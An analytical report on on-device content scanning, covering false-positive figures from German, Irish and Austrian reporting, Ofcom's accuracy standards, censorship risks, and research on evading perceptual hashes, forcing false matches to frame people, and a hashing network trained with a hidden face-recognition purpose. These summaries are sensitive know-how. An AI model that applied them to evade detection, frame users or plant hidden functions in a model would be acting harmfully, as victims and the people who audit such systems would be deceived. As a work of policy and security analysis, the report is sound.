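The largest set of figures comes from Germany. NCMEC sent the BKA, the federal criminal police, 205,728 reports in 2024. Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law, according to a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the commissioner against child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The other 99,375, or 48%, were not. The share was similar a year earlier, when the BKA received 180,287 reports and found 89,336 of them relevant, according to a government answer to the Bundestag (2025). *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the BKA was still getting more than 500 reports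 a day, only slightly more than half of them relevant.

The rest were not necessarily false reports, although Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, called them that. A picture can be illegal in the United States, or break a company's rules, without being a crime in Germany. The German totals also mix reports that began with a hash match, a classifier or a complaint from another user, so they are weak evidence about any one kind of scanner. Nobody can calculate a false positive rate from them, because the number of innocent messages the companies checked has not been published. The totals do measure the precision of the whole process for the German police, meaning the share of reports they receive that involve a crime under German law.

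Few other countries publish as much. Karner (2026), Austria's interior minister, told parliament that his police had received 21,830 NCMEC reports in 2025. When a member asked how many the police had discarded, Karner replied that they checked every report, but gave no number. In Ireland, the police received 4,192 NCMEC referrals in 2020 and confirmed abuse material in 852, according to figures the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained. They classed 471 as false positives, and the rest fell into neither category.

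Hash matching alone is more reliable, but it still has the base-rate problem. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn matched files from 75 European accounts with known abuse material, and its reviewers confirmed 31. People probably post very little abuse material on a site for job-seekers, so a few dozen mistakes among a huge number of innocent files were enough to outnumber the correct matches.

Hotline reports allow a comparison with human judgement, because members of the public send in material that looks illegal to them. Stopline, Austria's hotline, received 40,831 reports of child sexual abuse material between January and July 2025 and judged 32,293 (79%) of them illegal. heise online's *Youth Protection 2025* gives an accuracy of 74% for the 28,598 reports that a German hotline, the FSM, received in 2025. Stopline also takes reports of National Socialist content, which Austrian law bans,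 and nearly all of those reports were mistaken.

| Reports | How they began | Received | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC to Germany, 2024 | Mixed | 205,728 | 106,353 | 52% |
| NCMEC to Ireland, 2020 | Mixed | 4,192 | 852 | 20% |
| LinkedIn, European accounts, late 2021 | Hashes | 75 | 31 | 41% |
| Stopline, child abuse, early 2025 | User reports | 40,831 | 32,293 | 79% |
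| Stopline, National Socialism, early 2025 | User reports | 3,768 | 29 | 0.8% |

Each body applied its own test, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. The two Stopline rows can be compared, though, because they come from the same hotline in the same months. People who report a swastika may be looking at a history page, a film still, or something hateful that the law allows. A classifier trained on what the public finds objectionable would learn the same mistakes.

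### Britain's accuracy standards

Ofcom can order a company to use a scanner only if the software has met official standards of accuracy. The UK government published these standards on 4 September in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), where CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse. The government acted on advice from Ofcom, which had published a draft in May, subject to ministers' approval.

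The draft, in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), sets no maximum false positive rate. It describes an audit. The maker answers questions and submits evidence, and an assessor awards five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one point for evidence with notable limitations, and otherwise none. The assessor converts the points to scores out of 100 under four principles:

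- Technical performance covers error rates, the quality of the test data and whether results are repeatable.
- Fairness covers bias against groups of people, and whether Ofcom and the companies can understand the software's decisions.
- Robustness covers security, reliability and resistance to manipulation.
- Maintainability covers updates, monitoring and the handling of data.

Software must score at least 60 on every principle. Within the principles, it must score at least 80 on the objective concerning error rates and at least 40 on every other objective. It must also score at least 60 overall, with the first three principles counting for 30% each and maintainability for 10%. The overall minimum is redundant, since software that scores at least 60 on every principle also averages at least 60.

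The objective on error rates requires the maker to test the false positive rate, show that the software can detect its target, and use the results to determine that it is suitable for its intended setting. A maker could therefore earn good marks by thoroughly documenting a high false positive rate, unless the assessor decided that the rate made the software unsuitable. The draft allows that decision but doesn't give the assessor a numerical limit. If four questions covered this objective, a maker could reach 80 with full marks on three and "notable limitations" on the fourth.

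There is a reasonable case against a single limit on the false positive rate, because the same rate can give very high precision on a site full of abuse material and very low precision in family chats. A fixed number would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. The draft also says that accreditation does not commit Ofcom to ordering anyone to use the software. But the base-rate problem is a reason to limit false alarms per million messages in each setting, which the draft doesn't do either.

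The standards also apply to terrorism content, where context matters more. Under the draft, makers should compare the software's results with expert human judgement "particularly in complex or nuanced cases". An assessor may excuse a maker from this comparison if the maker developed the software without access to the data and has a valid reason for lacking evidence. That exception makes sense for abuse images, which few companies may lawfully hold.

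### What is a mistake about dissent?

Two analysts will usually agree on whether a picture of a child shows abuse, but they would have much more trouble agreeing on whether a message is disloyal. "The president must go" might be a demand, a quotation in a news report, the punchline of a joke or a line from a school play, and it might be lawful in every case. Engineers measure a false positive rate by comparing a model's decisions with the right answers, which they call ground truth. Dissent has no agreed ground truth, so in a censorship system the censor would supply the answers. A claim that such a scanner was 98% accurate would mean that its decisions matched the censor's 98% of the time.

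Quotation is a well-documented source of error. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) found that academic and commercial hate speech detectors often flagged posts that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it. Today's language models are much better at interpreting such posts, but people also make this mistake. In 2021 Facebook removed an Egyptian user's post that shared an Al Jazeera news item about a threat from Hamas's armed wing, and restored it only after its Oversight Board, which reviews disputed removals, took up the case.

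Officials can agree more often when a law spells out the offence. German federal police sort reported online posts by criminal provision, including section 188 of the criminal code, which covers insults to politicians. They recorded 1,528 posts under that section in the second quarter of 2025 alone. Yet prosecutors had disagreed with and sent back only 73 of the police's assessments since 2021, according to a government answer published by the Bundestag. Trained people can evidently apply a speech law consistently, and a model could learn to copy them. Its error rate could be low even if the law was unjust.

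The base rate can also favour a censor. Abuse images are rare, but on the eve of a general strike a large share of the country may be discussing it. If 1 message in 100 concerns the strike, a scanner with a 98% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate has 33% precision, compared with 0.05% in the first example. With a 0.1% false positive rate, its precision is 91%. Political scanning is therefore most precise when many people are discussing the same thing, which is also when a government is most likely to want it.

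### Would a censor mind the mistakes?

A censor might readily accept a high false positive rate, because the mistakes mainly harm the people whose innocent messages disappear. Those people may never learn why it happened. People who can't tell what is banned may also avoid saying things that are allowed, so mistakes can suppress more speech than the written rule would. Companies can also have an incentive to block too much, as do the Chinese game makers that block more than the rules require.

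At a 2% false positive rate, anyone who sent 50 messages a day would lose about one of them, including doctors, shopkeepers and the government's own officials. People would soon notice and start to repeat important messages or phone instead, so the blocking would no longer be hidden. Loyal citizens would have a daily reason to resent the software. At 0.1%, the same person would lose a message about every three weeks, which is easier to mistake for a bad connection.

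Reports create a different problem, because somebody has to read them. If one reviewer checks a thousand messages a day, the 2 million false flags in the first example need 2,000 reviewers, each of whom would find a genuine target about once every two days. With the 52 billion messages a day assumed earlier for China, the censors would need about a million reviewers. German police already struggle with far fewer reports. heise online's *Sexual abuse* describes BKA staff as overwhelmed and says that about 205,000 reports in 2024 led them to refer cases to state authorities 16,000 times.

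Punishing people because of mistaken flags could also weaken deterrence. Fear keeps people quiet if they believe silence will protect them. If the police question loyal citizens almost as often as dissidents, loyalty offers little protection, and some people may decide they have nothing to lose by speaking. But a government that wants general fear more than obedience to a particular rule may find arbitrary punishment useful.

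How many false matches a government will tolerate therefore depends on what the scanner does after a match. A mistaken warning irritates the user only briefly, so a government could show many of them. Routinely blocking messages requires a much lower false positive rate, and reporting users requires either good precision or a threshold that focuses reports on people with many flags. For a day or two before a strike, though, a government might accept almost any number of wrongly blocked messages, then restore the lower false positive rate before most people had worked out what was wrong with their phones.

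## Can people get around a scanner, or turn it against others?

People who work out that their phones are blocking messages can use the scanner's files on the phone to look for a way around it. When a company scans on its own servers, outsiders can test the scanner only by submitting files and checking the results, and the company may notice someone who submits thousands of slightly different ones. With on-device scanning, the model must be stored on the phone, and often the target list is too. Anyone who copies these files can test content against them on another computer as often as they like, without the company's knowledge.

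### What can people extract from a phone?

Apple's scanning plan, announced in August 2021, relied on NeuralHash, a perceptual hash computed by a small neural network. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, reported on 18 August that somebody had already found it in iOS 14.3, which was then on people's iPhones. Others had worked out how it operated and produced two different pictures with the same hash. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, copied Google Messages' nudity classifier from a phone and found ways to make it miss nude images and flag images without nudity.

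Encrypting the model gives limited protection, because the phone has to decrypt it to run it. A better defence is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip that even the phone's owner cannot read. *THEMIS*, a paper on protecting models inside apps, calls this a robust solution but notes that few mobile apps have adopted it. Since millions of phones carry the same model, anyone who extracts it from one phone can share it with everyone else.

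A target list extracted from a scanner can itself cause harm. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) recovered the rough shapes of pictures from their hashes. PhotoDNA, made by Microsoft, is the main perceptual hash that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) uses to detect abuse images. A leaked list could therefore partly reveal what was done to the victims. Apple planned to put only an encrypted list on its phones.

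Written rules for a language model reveal even more, because anyone can read them. *6th August 2024* (Willison, 2024) quotes an instruction in Apple's software for a model to classify picture requests as safe or unsafe. The unsafe categories include drugs, nudity and "Terrorism or extremism". If a censor stored its rules in the same way, protesters could learn what to avoid and journalists could learn what the government feared. The censor could hide the wording by training the rules into the model instead, but the rules would then take longer to change.

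### Pictures altered to escape detection

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) is the best-known early test of evasion. It covered five perceptual hashes, including Meta's PDQ, and used 100,000 ordinary pictures as a mock target list. A program altered 1,000 of these pictures until they no longer matched, while keeping them looking nearly the same. The program needed access to the hash each picture produced, but not to details of how the algorithm worked. Over ten repetitions, it succeeded with more than 99.9% of the pictures.

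A company could respond by accepting looser matches, at the price of more false flags. PDQ produces a hash of 256 bits. Jain and colleagues estimated the number of false flags if WhatsApp used it on the 4.5 billion pictures its users shared each day in 2017:

| Bits that may differ | Innocent pictures flagged a day |
|---|---|
| 70 | About 1 million |
| 85 | About 130 million |
| 90 | About 1.6 billion |

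If each reviewer checked a thousand pictures a day, the middle setting would need 130,000 reviewers. Facebook had 15,000 human moderators in 2021, according to Abelson and colleagues. Even at the loosest setting, with a list of 500,000 pictures, 23% of the altered ones escaped, and the system caught the rest only because they happened to resemble some other picture on the list. Adding altered copies to the list would not help much, because the program could produce many versions of one picture with very different hashes.

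Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, copied NeuralHash from a Mac and tested it on 10,000 photographs. Using this copy, they could change the hash of every photograph with alterations people would hardly notice. They first counted a one-bit change as a success, though a scanner that allowed near matches would ignore so small a change. They also succeeded every time when they required more than half of the bits to change.

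Newer hashes still have this weakness. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight hashes in *Double Down on Defense*, most of them designed after NeuralHash. Attackers with full knowledge of the hash evaded it 98.6% of the time on average, while those who could not see inside the model succeeded 20.6% of the time. A company gives up that difference in protection when it puts the model on a phone, where attackers can inspect it.

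Sun and colleagues also developed a two-part defence that reduced the success rate of fully informed attackers to 11.8%. The matching software compares many slightly noisy copies of the two pictures and takes the majority verdict, and the publisher makes small changes to the original picture beforehand so that later copies are harder to disguise. With the first part alone, attackers succeeded 43.8% of the time.

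The second part suits a photo agency protecting its own pictures, which it can prepare before release. A child-protection organisation receives abuse images after offenders have shared them, and a censor cannot prepare a dissident's leaflet before it goes out. The defence also made some hashes worse at recognising copies after ordinary edits, and for one of them the share of missed copies rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. The tests also assumed that attackers could not interfere with the matching software, which is reasonable for a server but not for a phone whose owner has modified it.

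### Pictures altered to cause a match

An attacker can also alter an innocent picture so that a scanner flags it as a forbidden one. Struppek and colleagues used 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for a list of abuse images. They then tried to alter 10,000 unrelated pictures so that each matched one of the dog photographs, and succeeded with 91%. Some had visible patches of colour, but many looked almost unchanged, including a photograph of a protest march. By 2026, Deryck and colleagues could force matches in PhotoDNA in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with a success rate close to 100%.

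Sometimes nobody has to alter anything. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, compared about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces and found different, unmodified pictures with identical NeuralHash values. Apple reproduced their results. With PhotoDNA, they tried two of the thresholds that earlier research had recommended:

| PhotoDNA threshold | False matches found | Visually identical pictures missed |
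|---|---|---|
| 150 (stricter) | 1 | 24.1% |
| 175 (looser) | 32 | 17.8% |

A scanner compares every picture with the whole list, so the chance of a false match grows with the length of the list. The stricter threshold produced one false match among roughly 20 billion pairs. At that rate, a scanner with a list of a million faces would wrongly flag about one face photograph in 20,000. At the looser threshold, it would wrongly flag about one in 600. The researchers had no access to abuse images, and a collection of mostly frontal portraits may produce more false matches than a varied one. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a match as proof of guilt until somebody has looked at the picture.

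To frame an opponent, an attacker would need a picture that matches the list and a way to get it onto the opponent's phone, which messaging apps make easy. Apple's plan would have given some protection, because the attacker would have needed to plant about 30 such pictures, and a reviewer would then have seen that they were harmless. The attack is more dangerous where a match automatically closes an account or leads the police to seize a phone before anyone checks the picture. Even if the police soon clear the suspect, they may keep the phone for weeks and learn the names of everyone in it.

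The same method could overwhelm the reviewers. If a million people saved a popular joke image that somebody had altered to match the list, a thousand reviewers would need a full day to clear the reports. Software could dismiss exact copies once a reviewer had cleared the first, so a serious attacker would have to spread many different pictures. Muffett, a British security specialist, argued in March 2026 that a hostile state could use on-device scanning in a similar way, to mount a denial-of-service attack on the entire UK government.

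Struppek and colleagues describe how a government could use a scanner to identify its critics. It could take pictures that appeal to them, alter the pictures to match entries on the abuse list, spread them on social media, and see whose phones report a match. The government would need access to the reports, but it would not have to add anything political to the list, so an auditor who examined the list would find only abuse images.

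Framing someone with text takes no technical skill. Anyone can send a forbidden slogan to a rival, and a scanner that checks incoming messages will flag the rival's phone. Even YY's reports on senders named the intended recipient. A censor's opponents could also set off false alarms on purpose. If thousands of people wrote "general strike" in messages about football, a keyword filter would flag them all. A language model might recognise that the messages were about football, unless the writers made them more convincing.

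### How well do models read coded language?

A picture has millions of pixels that can change without anyone noticing, but a changed word is visible. People who disguise text therefore rely on readers to work out what they mean. In Chinese they often use homophones, because many characters sound alike. For example, "This building is sheltered from the wind" sounds much like "This idiot has gone crazy".

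That example comes from *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of 500 posts with such substitutions from the Chinese platform RedNote. Half were offensive and half were innocent wordplay or typing errors. The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, found 54% of the disguised insults. An open model with 7 billion parameters found 42% and wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 innocent posts, or 8%. That rate would be far too high for blocking messages, although these posts were harder to classify than ordinary conversation. Two models did better when the researchers also gave them each post in pinyin, which spells out Chinese sounds in Latin letters, with GPT-4o's detection rate rising from 44% to 50%.

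Later models recognize coded language in English fairly well. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 45% of which contained coded language. The model classified 78.5% of the posts correctly, and 84.3% when its instructions described eleven ways of disguising meaning, such as emoji, abbreviations and metaphor. Older classifiers got about 68% right on codewords absent from their training data. TOM-Skype's censors collected codewords such as "May 35th" before blocking them, and a censor with a current language model therefore has less need to do so.

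GPT-5.4 runs on servers, however, and the models that fit on phones are weaker. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty" (2026)* tests models on coded Chinese reviews and scores them by F1, which combines precision with the detection rate and has a maximum of 1. On ambiguous homophones, GPT-5-mini scored 0.63 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.59, while two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.30 and 0.26. Both open models date from 2024, so newer ones of that size may do better, but most flagship phones can't run language models that large. None of the three studies tested political messages specifically.

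In March 2020 Chinese censors deleted a magazine interview with Ai Fen, a doctor in Wuhan who had warned colleagues about the new coronavirus. To get around the censors, readers reposted it in emoji, in Morse code, backwards and as pictures of text. A capable model could decode many of these versions today. Pictures of text offer little protection on a phone that can already recognise words in photographs, because the scanner can extract the words and pass them to a language model. Handwriting and distorted lettering are harder for both machines and people to read.

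A code that two friends have agreed on in person is much safer. If "Grandma's cake is ready" means the march will go ahead, nothing in the message gives it away. But a call to a mass demonstration has to make sense to strangers. "32x2" could refer to 4 June because many readers could solve the puzzle, but so could the censors. A code obscure enough to be safe can therefore coordinate a small group, but not a mass demonstration.

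### Leaving the scanned channel

Avoiding a scanner is often easier than fooling it. People can leave a scanned messaging app for another. If the scanner is in the operating system, some can escape it by installing a different version of Android or going back to an old phone that no longer receives updates. People can also meet in person or print leaflets.

Each of these methods has a drawback. Switching phones or apps works only if everyone in the conversation switches too. An old phone also stops receiving security fixes, which makes it easier for the police to break into, and it will eventually stop running the apps that everyone else uses. Leaflets need no software, but whoever distributes them has to carry them past surveillance cameras.

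Companies can block some workarounds with a software update. After a lone protester hung banners from a Beijing bridge in October 2022, people in China used AirDrop to pass his slogans to nearby phones. The following month, Apple limited iPhones in China to accepting files from strangers for ten minutes at a time. It later extended the limit to other countries and presented it as a way to reduce unwanted files.

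### What closes the exits?

The bootloader is the program that starts a phone's operating system. A locked bootloader checks the system's digital signature and refuses to start one that the manufacturer has not approved. Apple does not let owners unlock the bootloader on iPhones, but some Android manufacturers do on their phones. Locking protects owners from thieves and malware, but it also prevents owners from replacing a system that contains a scanner.

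Device attestation extends this control to online services. It is a cryptographic check that a device runs approved, unmodified software, and it usually works like this:

1. The service sends the phone a random number that it has not used before.
2. A protected part of the phone signs the number together with a statement about the phone's software, using a secret key that the owner cannot copy.
3. The service checks the signature and the statement, and can refuse to deal with a phone that fails.

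Many banking apps already refuse to run on modified phones. If a government made messaging services do the same, anyone who removed the scanner would lose contact with everybody on those services. This check, called attestation, would not stop someone from altering a picture on another computer and sending it from an approved phone. It could also shut out the researchers who exposed earlier scanners, since they often need a modified phone to examine how an app behaves.

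A government can also make other apps hard to get. In 2019 Apple removed HKmap.live, which Hong Kong protesters used to track the police, from its app store. In April 2024 China's internet regulator ordered Apple to remove WhatsApp, Signal, Telegram and Threads from its Chinese store, and Apple complied. Android owners can usually install apps from outside Google's store, but Google announced in 2025 that it would start requiring the developers of those apps to verify their identities too.

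Identity rules make a second phone less useful because they remove its anonymity, though they do not block any messages. China requires people to register SIM cards under their real names, and since December 2019 mobile companies have had to scan the faces of customers who take out a new number. The police can therefore trace a spare phone with its own number to the same person, unless somebody else registered the number.

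North Korea probably has the tightest controls. Its phones open only files that the government has signed or that the owner created on the same device. Martyn Williams and Niklaus Schiess reported in 2022 that a few technically trained North Koreans had broken these restrictions. Even a state that controls the hardware, software and network may fail to stop its best programmers, though most other people have little choice but to use the phones as they are.

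### Who has to be stopped?

Serious criminals have the most reason to learn how to evade a scanner, because they have the most to lose. They do not all need technical skill, since one person can write a program for the others to use. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that large-scale scanning with NeuralHash would probably flag many innocent people, and that people who deliberately share illegal material could evade it fairly easily.

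But many offenders are careless. Industry reports led to thousands of British arrests and interviews in 2021, although most scanning then took place on servers that offenders could have avoided. A scanner that catches only careless people can still protect children. Its defenders have to show that it would catch enough of them to justify searching everyone's phone, and experiments on evasion alone cannot settle whether it would.

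A government that wants to prevent a mass movement doesn't need its scanner to catch the experts. A few hundred trained activists with modified phones can't hold a general strike by themselves. They need to reach people who have never changed a setting on their phones and who will forward a message only if it takes a few seconds.

Suppose that everyone who receives a call to protest forwards it to three new people. If the scanner blocks a share b of those messages, each reader brings in an average of R new readers:

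R = 3 × (1 − b)

The message keeps spreading while R is above 1, so the scanner has to block more than two-thirds of the messages to make it die out. If it blocks 80%, R is 0.6, and 100 organisers will reach about 150 other people before the chain ends. If it blocks 54%, the share of disguised insults that o3-mini detected, R is about 1.4 and the message continues to spread, though much more slowly than it would without the scanner.

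Real networks are less regular. A popular singer or a foreign radio station can reach a million people without anyone forwarding a message, and neighbours talk in person. People may also try harder to get around a block once they know about it. Even so, a scanner that misses a fifth of all messages could still stop a call to protest from spreading from phone to phone, though an investigator using it might miss the offenders who hid most carefully.

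## Does scanning spread beyond its first purpose?

No government in the UK, the EU or the US has proposed scanning phones for calls to protest. The systems under discussion there look for child abuse material or nudity, and somebody would have to redirect one before it could stop a political message. Critics expect this to happen. They call it function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond its original one, and their argument has four premises:

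1. The scanner is general, so it could look for other things.
2. Changing its target is cheap.
3. Outsiders cannot see the change.
4. Sooner or later, somebody with power will want it.

Balsa and Shvartzshnaider put function creep first among the dangers of on-device scanning, although they think scanning violates privacy norms even if its scope never grows.

The premises do not prove that a scanner will be used for other purposes, because a court, a parliament or a company could still refuse to allow it. Secrecy matters less to the argument than it may seem, since a government can expand scanning by changing the law in public.

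### How much work is it to change the target?

A scanner's recognition software is often narrow. HarmBlock's image model, for example, cannot detect a call to strike. The access to messages or the screen, the blocking code and the update system are easier to reuse. Once a phone has those, the operator only has to change what the scanner recognises.

| Change | What the operator needs | What the scanner then catches | What someone who extracts the files finds |
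|---|---|---|---|
| Add a hash | One copy of the item | Copies and near copies | One more unreadable entry |
| Retrain a classifier | Many labelled examples, and time to train and test | New items of the same kind | A different file of numbers |
| Edit a language model's instructions | A sentence | Whatever the model thinks the sentence describes | The sentence, if the phone stores it as text |

None of these changes is broad, quick and well hidden at once. A new hash catches only one item, a classifier needs training examples, and a journalist who found a language model's instructions could publish them. The critics are right that changing the target is easy and that outsiders may not see it, but a censor who wants to stop a whole subject will find it harder to do so both quickly and secretly.

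### A fingerprint that also recognises a face

Whoever supplies the hashing software can hide a second function in it, not just an extra entry on a list. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained a perceptual hash to recognise one person's face while still finding copies of listed pictures.

The researchers trained ten neural networks in the ordinary way, only to find copies. They trained ten more with an additional task, using 100 photographs of one person, which they labelled as though they were all copies of the same picture. They gave every photograph of anybody else its own label, so that the network would not learn to recognise faces in general. Training reduced a weighted sum of the errors on the two tasks, where w is the weight of the hidden one:

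L = (1 − w) × L(copies) + w × L(face)

The table gives the median results.

| Test | Ordinary hash | Hash with a hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of listed pictures found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| New photographs of the target person found | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Photographs of other people mistaken for the target, per million | 5.7 | 82.7 |
| All innocent pictures flagged by the complete system, per million | 2,873 | 2,774 |

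The hidden task did not make the hash worse at its declared job or increase the total number of false flags. Success varied considerably between targets. A network trained to look for ten people at once still found 51% of new photographs of them.

The target list must also contain an entry that the face will match. Adding 100 portraits to a list of abuse images would be conspicuous, so the researchers averaged the portraits' hashes into one. They then slightly altered a picture that stood in for an illegal image until its hash matched the average. One such picture was enough, and an auditor who looked through the list would see only images that belonged there.

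Jain and colleagues do not claim that the hidden purpose is undetectable. An auditor who tested the scanner with photographs of the target would notice that it flagged them unusually often, but would first have to guess who the target was.

An attacker would have to supply the network, get a picture onto the list and see what the scanner flagged. A police agency that ran the whole system could do all three. The attack would be much harder if a company built its own network, and the training would not work on PhotoDNA or PDQ, which engineers designed by hand. The system in the experiment also made too many mistakes for practical use. At its error rate, it would wrongly flag about 12 million of the pictures WhatsApp users shared each day in 2017. But a much stricter threshold barely affected the hidden task, and the system still found 65.5% of the target's photographs.

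A scanner like this could help the police find an organiser in hiding when a friend shared a photograph from a birthday party, even though it would not block any messages.

Levy and Robinson proposed an audited common list, which would stop a government from adding a protest leaflet. But the altered picture in this experiment would pass the audit because the change is in the network.

### Filters that grew

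The history of earlier filters is evidence of whether anyone would want such changes. Most ran on servers or networks, where the operator could change the target without altering anything on users' phones.

| Filter | How its scope grew | Who decided, and by what legal step | In public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British internet blocking | Abuse images (2004), copyright (2011), trade marks (2014) | The High Court, by injunction | Yes |
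| Large platforms' hash matching | Abuse images (2009), terrorist content (2016) | The companies, with no new law | They announced it but kept the list secret |
| Ofcom's rules on hash matching | Abuse images (2025), intimate images and terrorist content (2026) | Ofcom, by amending its codes, subject to Parliament | Yes, after consultation |
| Apple's Communication Safety | Nudity, then gore and violence | Apple, with no new law | Yes |
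| Russia's website blacklist | Child abuse, drugs and suicide (2012), calls to unauthorised protests (2014) | Parliament, by statute | Yes |

Britain is the clearest example of one filter leading to another. In 2004 the telephone company BT voluntarily began to block web pages on the Internet Watch Foundation's list of abuse images. Film studios later asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. In *Twentieth Century Fox v. BT* (2011), Mr Justice Arnold agreed, using a power in copyright law, partly because BT already had a suitable system and used it for another purpose. In *Cartier v. BSkyB* (2014), he ordered internet providers to block sites selling counterfeit luxury goods. No statute specifically provided for such orders in trade mark cases, so he relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions.

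The internet providers applied new lists from other people to block pirated films and fake watches, which the IWF did not add to its own list. A promise that one list will contain only abuse images therefore does not limit what else a filter may block.

Ofcom's rules have grown faster. The first codes, which came into force in March 2025, recommended hash matching for abuse images. Ofcom then consulted on extending it to intimate images shared without consent, and brought its decision forward because women and girls urgently needed better protection. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published in May, confirmed the measure. A ministerial statement of 1 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), describes the amendment as setting a "clear legal expectation" that the relevant services will use hash matching or something equivalent.

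In November, the government presented further amendments to Parliament, including one that recommends hash matching for terrorist content. Murray (2026), the online safety minister, explains in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* that Ofcom may issue them if neither House objects within 40 days, and that they would come into force 21 days later. He adds that Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against more harms. In about 20 months, hash matching has expanded from one category of content to three. Each extension has a defensible purpose, and Ofcom made them all openly.

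The category of terrorist content can also grow without any change to the scanning rules. In July 2025 the British Parliament approved a ban under terrorism law on Palestine Action, a protest group that had damaged military aircraft. Inviting support for the group became a crime, so a leaflet that was lawful in June could count as terrorist content in July. One of the group's founders challenged the ban in court. There is no evidence that any platform used hash matching against the group's supporters.

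Russia extended its website blocking from child protection to political dissent. Its 2012 blacklist law was meant to protect children from sites showing abuse or promoting drugs and suicide. At the end of 2013 parliament openly passed another law, which let prosecutors have sites blocked without a court order if they called for unauthorised protests. In March 2014 the authorities used it to block three opposition news sites and the blog of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The news sites had been blocked for six years when the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in *OOO Flavus v. Russia* (2020), that blocking them had violated freedom of expression.

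### Europol's request

Police agencies also asked for wider use of scanning before any scanner existed. In 2022, soon after the European Commission proposed compulsory scanning for child abuse, Europol, the EU's police agency, met a senior Commission official. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* reports that Europol suggested using the technology to look for other material too. According to the minutes, it said, "All data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement." Europol also wanted no limits on how it could use the data, according to Techzine's *Europol sought unlimited access to data from chat services*.

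Europol asked for a broader scanner within weeks of the proposal. The public learned of this only because somebody obtained the minutes through a freedom of information request. But the proposed law still covers only child sexual abuse, so Europol did not get what it asked for.

In an earlier dispute, the EU's data-protection supervisor did enforce a limit on Europol's use of AI, but the limit lasted less than a year. Europol had helped to pass on messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that police had broken into. It kept a copy, and by 2021 it planned to train seven AI models on the messages. The supervisor began a formal review, and Europol paused the work. Computer Weekly notes that Europol then lacked a legal mandate to develop and use AI for criminal investigations. The EU expanded Europol's mandate in June 2022. Europol says that its use of personal data is tightly supervised.

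### Plans that stopped or shrank

In 2009 the German parliament passed a law under which the federal police would draw up a secret list of child abuse sites for internet providers to block. More than 130,000 people signed a petition against it, many of them worried that the list would grow. The blocking never began, because the government told the police not to use the law and parliament repealed it in 2011.

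Australia's government also abandoned a plan for a compulsory filter in 2012 because of public opposition. Instead, it had internet providers block a list of the worst abuse sites under an existing telecommunications law that required them to help the authorities. The following year, Australians discovered that the corporate regulator had quietly used the same law, without asking anybody, to block sites suspected of investment fraud. One of its requests also cut off about 1,200 unrelated websites that shared an internet address with the target.

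Drafts of the EU's permanent law have become narrower. A 2024 Belgian compromise dropped the scanning of text and audio but kept it for photographs, videos and links, according to TechRadar's *Proposed EU Chat Control law wants permission to scan your WhatsApp messages*. People who refused scanning would have been unable to send them. EU governments later gave up compulsory scanning. Apple had already dropped its own scanning plan, and China had failed to put Green Dam on every new PC.

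Ofcom's decision on fraud is a weaker counter-example than it seems, because Ofcom dropped its proposal over doubts about the detection tools. It was right not to require tools it did not trust, but better AI would remove that objection. According to the consumer organisation Which?, the proposal would have covered services with more than 7 million monthly users and at least a medium risk of fraud, and those with more than 700,000 and a high risk. Martin reports that next year's consultation will cover how to tackle harms other than abuse images. Earlier in 2026, Ofcom also said it intended to propose automatic detection of fraudulent advertisements.

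Antivirus software is the best counter-example. For decades it has checked files on hundreds of millions of computers against lists that its makers update constantly and do not explain to users. Any of those makers could have added the fingerprint of a banned book. The most serious known allegation of misuse is a 2017 Wall Street Journal report that Russian intelligence had used software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, to search for American secrets. Kaspersky denied helping any government and said that its program had copied a file from an American intelligence worker's computer because the file contained malware. Even if the allegation is true, it is one case in a very large industry.

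### Why did some filters spread?

Most of the plans that failed met opposition before they took effect. Germans argued about a blocking system before it existed, and Apple's customers objected before the company switched its scanning on. Once a filter is running, its operator has already paid for it and the public is used to it. Anyone who wants to extend it can then ask for a small change, as the film studios did.

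That cannot explain antivirus software, which was running all along. Its users are the people it is supposed to protect, and they can remove it or buy a competitor's product, so a company that used it to censor them would risk losing its business. Nobody, by contrast, could escape Russia's blacklist by switching internet providers.

Buyers could not avoid Britain's planned nudity filter by choosing another brand, but adults could switch it off by proving their age. To use the filter against political messages between adults, a government would have to remove that option and change what the filter looks for.

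Pressure to expand scanning can come from companies as well as governments. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider argue that companies that have built age-checking systems have a financial incentive to sell checks to services that don't need them. The makers of scanning software would have a similar incentive to find new things to scan for.

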